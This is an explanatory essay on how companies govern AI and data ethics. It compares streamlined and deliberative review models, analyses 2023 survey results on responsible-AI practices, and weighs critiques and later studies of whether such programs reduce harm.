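If this law applied to a lender with CompuCredit's policy, the lender would have to tell customers about the scoring and explain its role when it cut their credit. The right to correct false data wouldn't help a customer who really had paid a marriage counselor, though a human reviewer might restore that customer's credit. Legal and privacy staff could handle the notices and requests as ordinary compliance work, and none of these duties would require the lender to consider whether counting such payments is ethical.

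Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the beginning of 2027 "the real start of the compliance era" for automated decisions because California's rules take effect then. The rules apply only when technology makes a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

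To meet that test, a company has to train the reviewer and let that person overrule the system, not just add a name to a form. Compliance therefore depends on how the company manages its staff. Hirsch and his co-authors also connect law with internal management. In their Ohio State University summary of the 2023 survey, they recommend the results to policymakers who want to make responsible AI management a legal requirement.

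## How are hard cases decided, and which arrangements seem to work?

A company has to notice that a use of AI raises an ethical question before it can decide whether that use is acceptable. *Business Data Ethics* describes two main ways that companies in the first study handled both tasks, which it calls streamlined and deliberative. A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A card issuer wants to count payments to marriage counselors against its customers, as CompuCredit did.

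### The streamlined model

In the streamlined model, members of a small ethics or privacy team tour the business units, meet the developers and ask about their projects. At the card issuer, a team member might visit the group that builds the scoring model, see marriage counselors on its list of merchants, and tell the group to remove them. If the group objected, the question would go to a senior privacy or ethics official, who at one company could bring in the CEO. They might settle it within days.

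All of this depends on someone visiting the deployment. One ethics specialist said that a team of 12 was trying to support 2,000 deployments around the world. That is about 167 per person, or a day and a half for each deployment in a working year of 250 days. The specialist had flown 250,000 miles that year and called the team's flagging of issues "very spotty, and ad hoc." Any of the small decisions in millions of lines of code might have serious consequences, and the team had no systematic way to find the ones that did.

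### The deliberative model

Most of the companies interviewed used an arrangement that one interviewee called "hub and spokes." They placed a junior privacy or ethics employee in each business unit, close to the engineers, to review projects using standards written by a central team. This employee decided the simple cases, perhaps after briefly consulting the legal department, and sent the harder ones to the central team. The hardest went to a data ethics committee. One interviewee compared this process to an emergency room, where staff treat cuts and scrapes but send broken bones to a doctor.

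At the card issuer, the privacy manager in the card unit might approve the use of late payments and send the question about marriage counselors to the committee. The committee would probably look for a version every member could accept, perhaps by dropping marriage counselors but keeping pawnshops. One real committee had to decide whether to sell technology to a customer who might share it with the Chinese government for surveillance. US law still allowed the sale at the time.

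This model can handle a lot of cases. One company did about 800 reviews a year, or roughly three every working day. For most, specialists sent the project to a security expert, a lawyer and an engineer, who signed off quickly. A big new project could take two weeks, with everyone involved working through it at a whiteboard.

But a committee can only consider the cases that reach it. A junior manager who works with the card business every day may see nothing unusual in the scoring, as CompuCredit's general counsel saw nothing unusual. At one company, the ethics lead had a partial remedy in the internal auditors, who were already visiting the business units and passed on anything that worried them.

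### Which model makes better decisions?

Hirsch and his colleagues expect the deliberative model to produce better decisions, because people with different expertise argue over each hard case. They suggest it is more common in heavily regulated industries, such as health care and finance, which can adapt the management systems they already have. Its main disadvantage is that it is slower. They think this will matter less over time, as committees turn their precedents into guidance and staff in the business units can decide more cases themselves. They predict that even companies in fast-moving industries will eventually prefer the deliberative model.

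The authors present these ideas as hypotheses, based on what they call a "rather limited interview sample." They didn't give the same cases to companies using different models, or check how the decisions affected people.

The evidence on the streamlined model is especially thin. A single interviewee is the book's source for the staffing figures, the complaint that the approach doesn't scale, and the direct line to the CEO. That person's company also had a standing board of outside advisers, which the authors associate with the deliberative model, so companies could evidently combine the two models.

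The prediction about speed is reasonable, but a senior official who decides cases alone can also keep a record of them, so precedents might make both models faster. Several people are more likely than one to think of the cardholder's family, but a committee whose members all come from consumer lending might still miss the problem.

### Suppliers and customers

Interviewees complained that the university review boards that inspired many ethics committees are slow, when "a month can be a killer for a project," and consider only what their own institution does. Some companies also looked beyond their own projects. One interviewee argued that one careless data supplier could ruin the reputation of every company it worked with, so all of them should have to make the same ethical commitments.

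If the card issuer bought its scores from another company, its own reviewers might never see the list of merchants. In their 2023 survey, Hirsch and colleagues found that 39% of companies reviewed the responsible AI policies of their suppliers and partners, and only 27% required them to follow particular policies or practices.

### What companies were doing in 2023

The survey asked about 14 activities:

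| Activity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Tracking laws and policies that could affect the company's AI | 94% |
| Identifying the main ways its AI might harm customers or others | 69% |
| Making a specific person responsible | 60% |
| Making a specific unit responsible | 60% |
| Adopting AI ethics principles | 59% |
| Setting up an internal committee | 56% |
| Writing internal policies | 53% |
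| Using differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to protect individuals | 52% |
| Reviewing suppliers' and partners' policies | 39% |
| Training employees | 37% |
| Requiring suppliers or partners to follow policies | 27% |
| Measuring the company's performance on responsible AI | 25% |
| Considering responsible AI in employees' evaluations or pay | 19% |
| Setting up an external advisory board | 13% |

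More companies watched for new laws than had identified whom their AI might harm. Most had put someone in charge of AI ethics, but only a quarter measured how well they were doing at it. The authors suggest that a lack of reliable metrics may be one reason.

Most of the programs were young. About 41% of respondents said theirs was just getting started, 36% said it was developing, and 10% called it well established. Another 14% said it did not exist or had not yet been implemented. Although 68% said responsible AI management was important or extremely important to their company, only 29% said the company had implemented it to a large or very large extent.

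The 63% who described their company's ethical judgment calls as "ad hoc" came from large companies about as often as from smaller ones (p = 0.13). Since 56% of companies had a committee, some probably had one and still made these decisions ad hoc, which can happen when a company sets up a committee without working out which cases should go to it.

### What the programs were worth to companies

Almost 40% of respondents, or about 19 people if the total was 48 as the published percentages suggest, said their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from responsible AI management. Nobody said it got none. Even the respondents who said their program was nonexistent or not yet implemented (apparently seven people) reported at least a little value from it. The answers may therefore partly reflect how much people believed in responsible AI management.

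Companies with more mature programs reported more value from them (rank correlation 0.50, where 1 would mean the two always rose together; p < 0.01). But the same person rated both maturity and value, and a manager who is proud of a program may rate it highly on both.

On a five-step scale from no value to a great deal, respondents gave product quality the highest average rating, 2.90. Competitive advantage came next at 2.62, followed by trustworthiness (2.52), lower legal risk (2.42), corporate values (2.09) and employee relations (1.64). Within product quality, respondents rated accuracy and meeting customers' expectations higher than having fewer defects. Hirsch and his co-authors think these results could lead companies to see responsible AI as a way to make better products rather than a way to avoid risk, though they note that the ratings of individual benefits differed only slightly.

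They also compared companies that did each activity with companies that did not:

| Activity | Benefit | Average rating without the activity | Average rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing internal policies | Trustworthiness | 2.00 | 2.96 |
| Requiring suppliers or partners to follow policies | Trustworthiness | 2.29 | 3.19 |
| Requiring suppliers or partners to follow policies | Competitive advantage | 2.40 | 3.25 |
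| Identifying possible harms | Product quality | 2.41 | 3.27 |
| Tracking laws and policies | Product quality | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| Training employees | Employee relations | 1.36 | 2.22 |
| Measuring the company's performance | Employee relations | 1.36 | 2.36 |

Identifying harms, training, measuring performance and making a specific person responsible also went with higher ratings for corporate values.

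The authors did not publish a separate test result for each link. They reported only links that met three conditions: statistical significance at the 90% level, a difference of at least 0.85 between the averages, and a correlation above 0.35. Comparing 14 activities with six kinds of benefit gives 84 pairs, and about eight of these would reach the 90% level by chance. The other two conditions should remove most of these false links, but they also select the largest differences, which small samples tend to exaggerate. The result for tracking laws is particularly weak because 94% of companies tracked them and at most about five did not.

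Even if the links are real, the direction of influence is unclear. Writing policies may make a company more trusted, as the authors suggest, or a company that cares about its reputation may be more likely to write policies. The authors say they had too few respondents to draw definite conclusions.

### Why business value is not evidence of less harm

Reducing harm can also benefit a company. If a company corrects a hiring tool that wrongly rejects women, it gets a better product and treats applicants more fairly. But the card issuer's policy could reduce defaults and raise profits while couples stayed away from counseling. The survey asked managers what their programs were worth to the company, so the couples' losses would not appear in the answers. If a committee stopped the policy, the company might report less value because it would lose the profit.

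Hirsch and his co-authors acknowledge that they measured managers' perceptions, and they call for research on the programs' actual outcomes. The ratings also leave out the programs' costs, so they do not show that the programs paid for themselves.

### How a company can weaken its own ethics program

Other researchers have been more skeptical of what such programs can do. The law professor Ari Waldman spent nearly four years studying privacy work at technology companies. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), he argues that these companies employ people who sincerely care about privacy but organize their work so that it rarely has more than a marginal effect on products. Managers, he writes, move money away from privacy, put privacy advocates under bosses who hold them back, and isolate their departments. Employees who spend their days checking boxes and keeping records come to mistake that work for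 protecting people.

This is a serious problem for both of the book's models, since in many companies the privacy office also ran data ethics. In a hub-and-spokes company, a junior privacy manager has to raise concerns about projects run by colleagues in the same business unit. Paul Ohm (2022), who reviewed Waldman's book for Jotwell, describes an "access trap," in which advocates raise only some of their objections for fear of losing their place in the discussion. A committee member who disliked the marriage-counseling policy might stay silent to save an objection for something worse, and the committee would record a consensus.

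The privacy scholar Daniel Solove doesn't share Waldman's view. In the introduction to TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, he writes that privacy programs are generally a good thing, though he thinks companies and lawmakers have to reckon with Waldman's critique. Fieldwork can't establish how often programs fail, even when it shows how they fail.

Incentives are part of the problem. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) drew on interviews with 17 people who worked on ethics at large technology companies. One said employees were rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks. At almost every meeting of ethics staff the researchers attended, people discussed how hard it was to get ethics into annual performance reviews. In Hirsch's 2023 survey, only 19% of companies considered responsible AI when they evaluated or paid employees, which suggests that this was still difficult.

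Moss and Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics Owners*, describe further obstacles. Silicon Valley's usual metrics often can't measure what ethics staff achieve, and companies have information about their users but little about anyone else their products affect. A card issuer knows a great deal about its cardholders' spending but almost nothing about their marriages. They also point out that ethical harms depend on circumstances, so one team's solution may not work for another. This may limit how much time a deliberative company can save by reusing old decisions.

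*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024), based on interviews with 16 practitioners from 13 companies, concluded that companies rarely oppose responsible AI but often neglect it when they have other priorities. Every participant said that fear of bad press motivated companies to do more. That fear could also make companies secretive. One would not talk publicly about its responsible AI work in case the attention led to criticism.

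### Have these practices spread?

Such secrecy complicates the largest recent study. For Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), researchers used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies around the world, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. They counted a practice only if a company clearly reported it:

- 40% reported oversight of AI by the board or a committee.
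- 31% reported a team or other resource for AI governance.
- 15.4% said they could trace the ethical effects of their AI to a responsible person or organization.
- 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.
- 3.8% reported an AI ethics committee.

Another 72% did not report any kind of AI impact assessment. Thomson Reuters says in its summary that these companies "conduct no AI impact assessments," but the data don't show that, because some may do assessments without disclosing them. Disclosures can also make practice look better than it is. For example, a company can announce a committee that rarely meets.

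The available figures don't show whether Hirsch and his colleagues were right to predict that data ethics committees would spread. Committees were more common in the 2023 survey than in the first one, but the two surveys can't establish a trend. The 3.8% comes from a far broader group and counts only committees that companies mention in public. The 40% with board or committee oversight looks more encouraging, but a board that discusses AI strategy may never hear about a case like marriage counseling.

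There is also little sign that researchers have begun to measure what these arrangements achieve. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large organizations in February and March 2024. They scored each organization on its management processes and on the safeguards it had put into its AI systems, and found a gap between planning and execution. Scoring processes and safeguards is closer to daily practice than asking whether a company has principles. But they asked only about safeguards against risks that the respondent had already identified as relevant, so an organization that failed to notice a risk would lose no points for lacking protection against it.

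Consultancies still mostly ask about business results. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in a global survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 81% of respondents said their company had become more innovative and 54% said its revenue growth had improved. Nearly all the organizations also reported financial losses from problems such as compliance failures and biased outputs. Like Hirsch's 2023 survey, this one recorded gains and losses to companies. None of these studies compares how often AI harms people under different arrangements, which is the kind of evaluation Hirsch and his colleagues call for at the end of their book.
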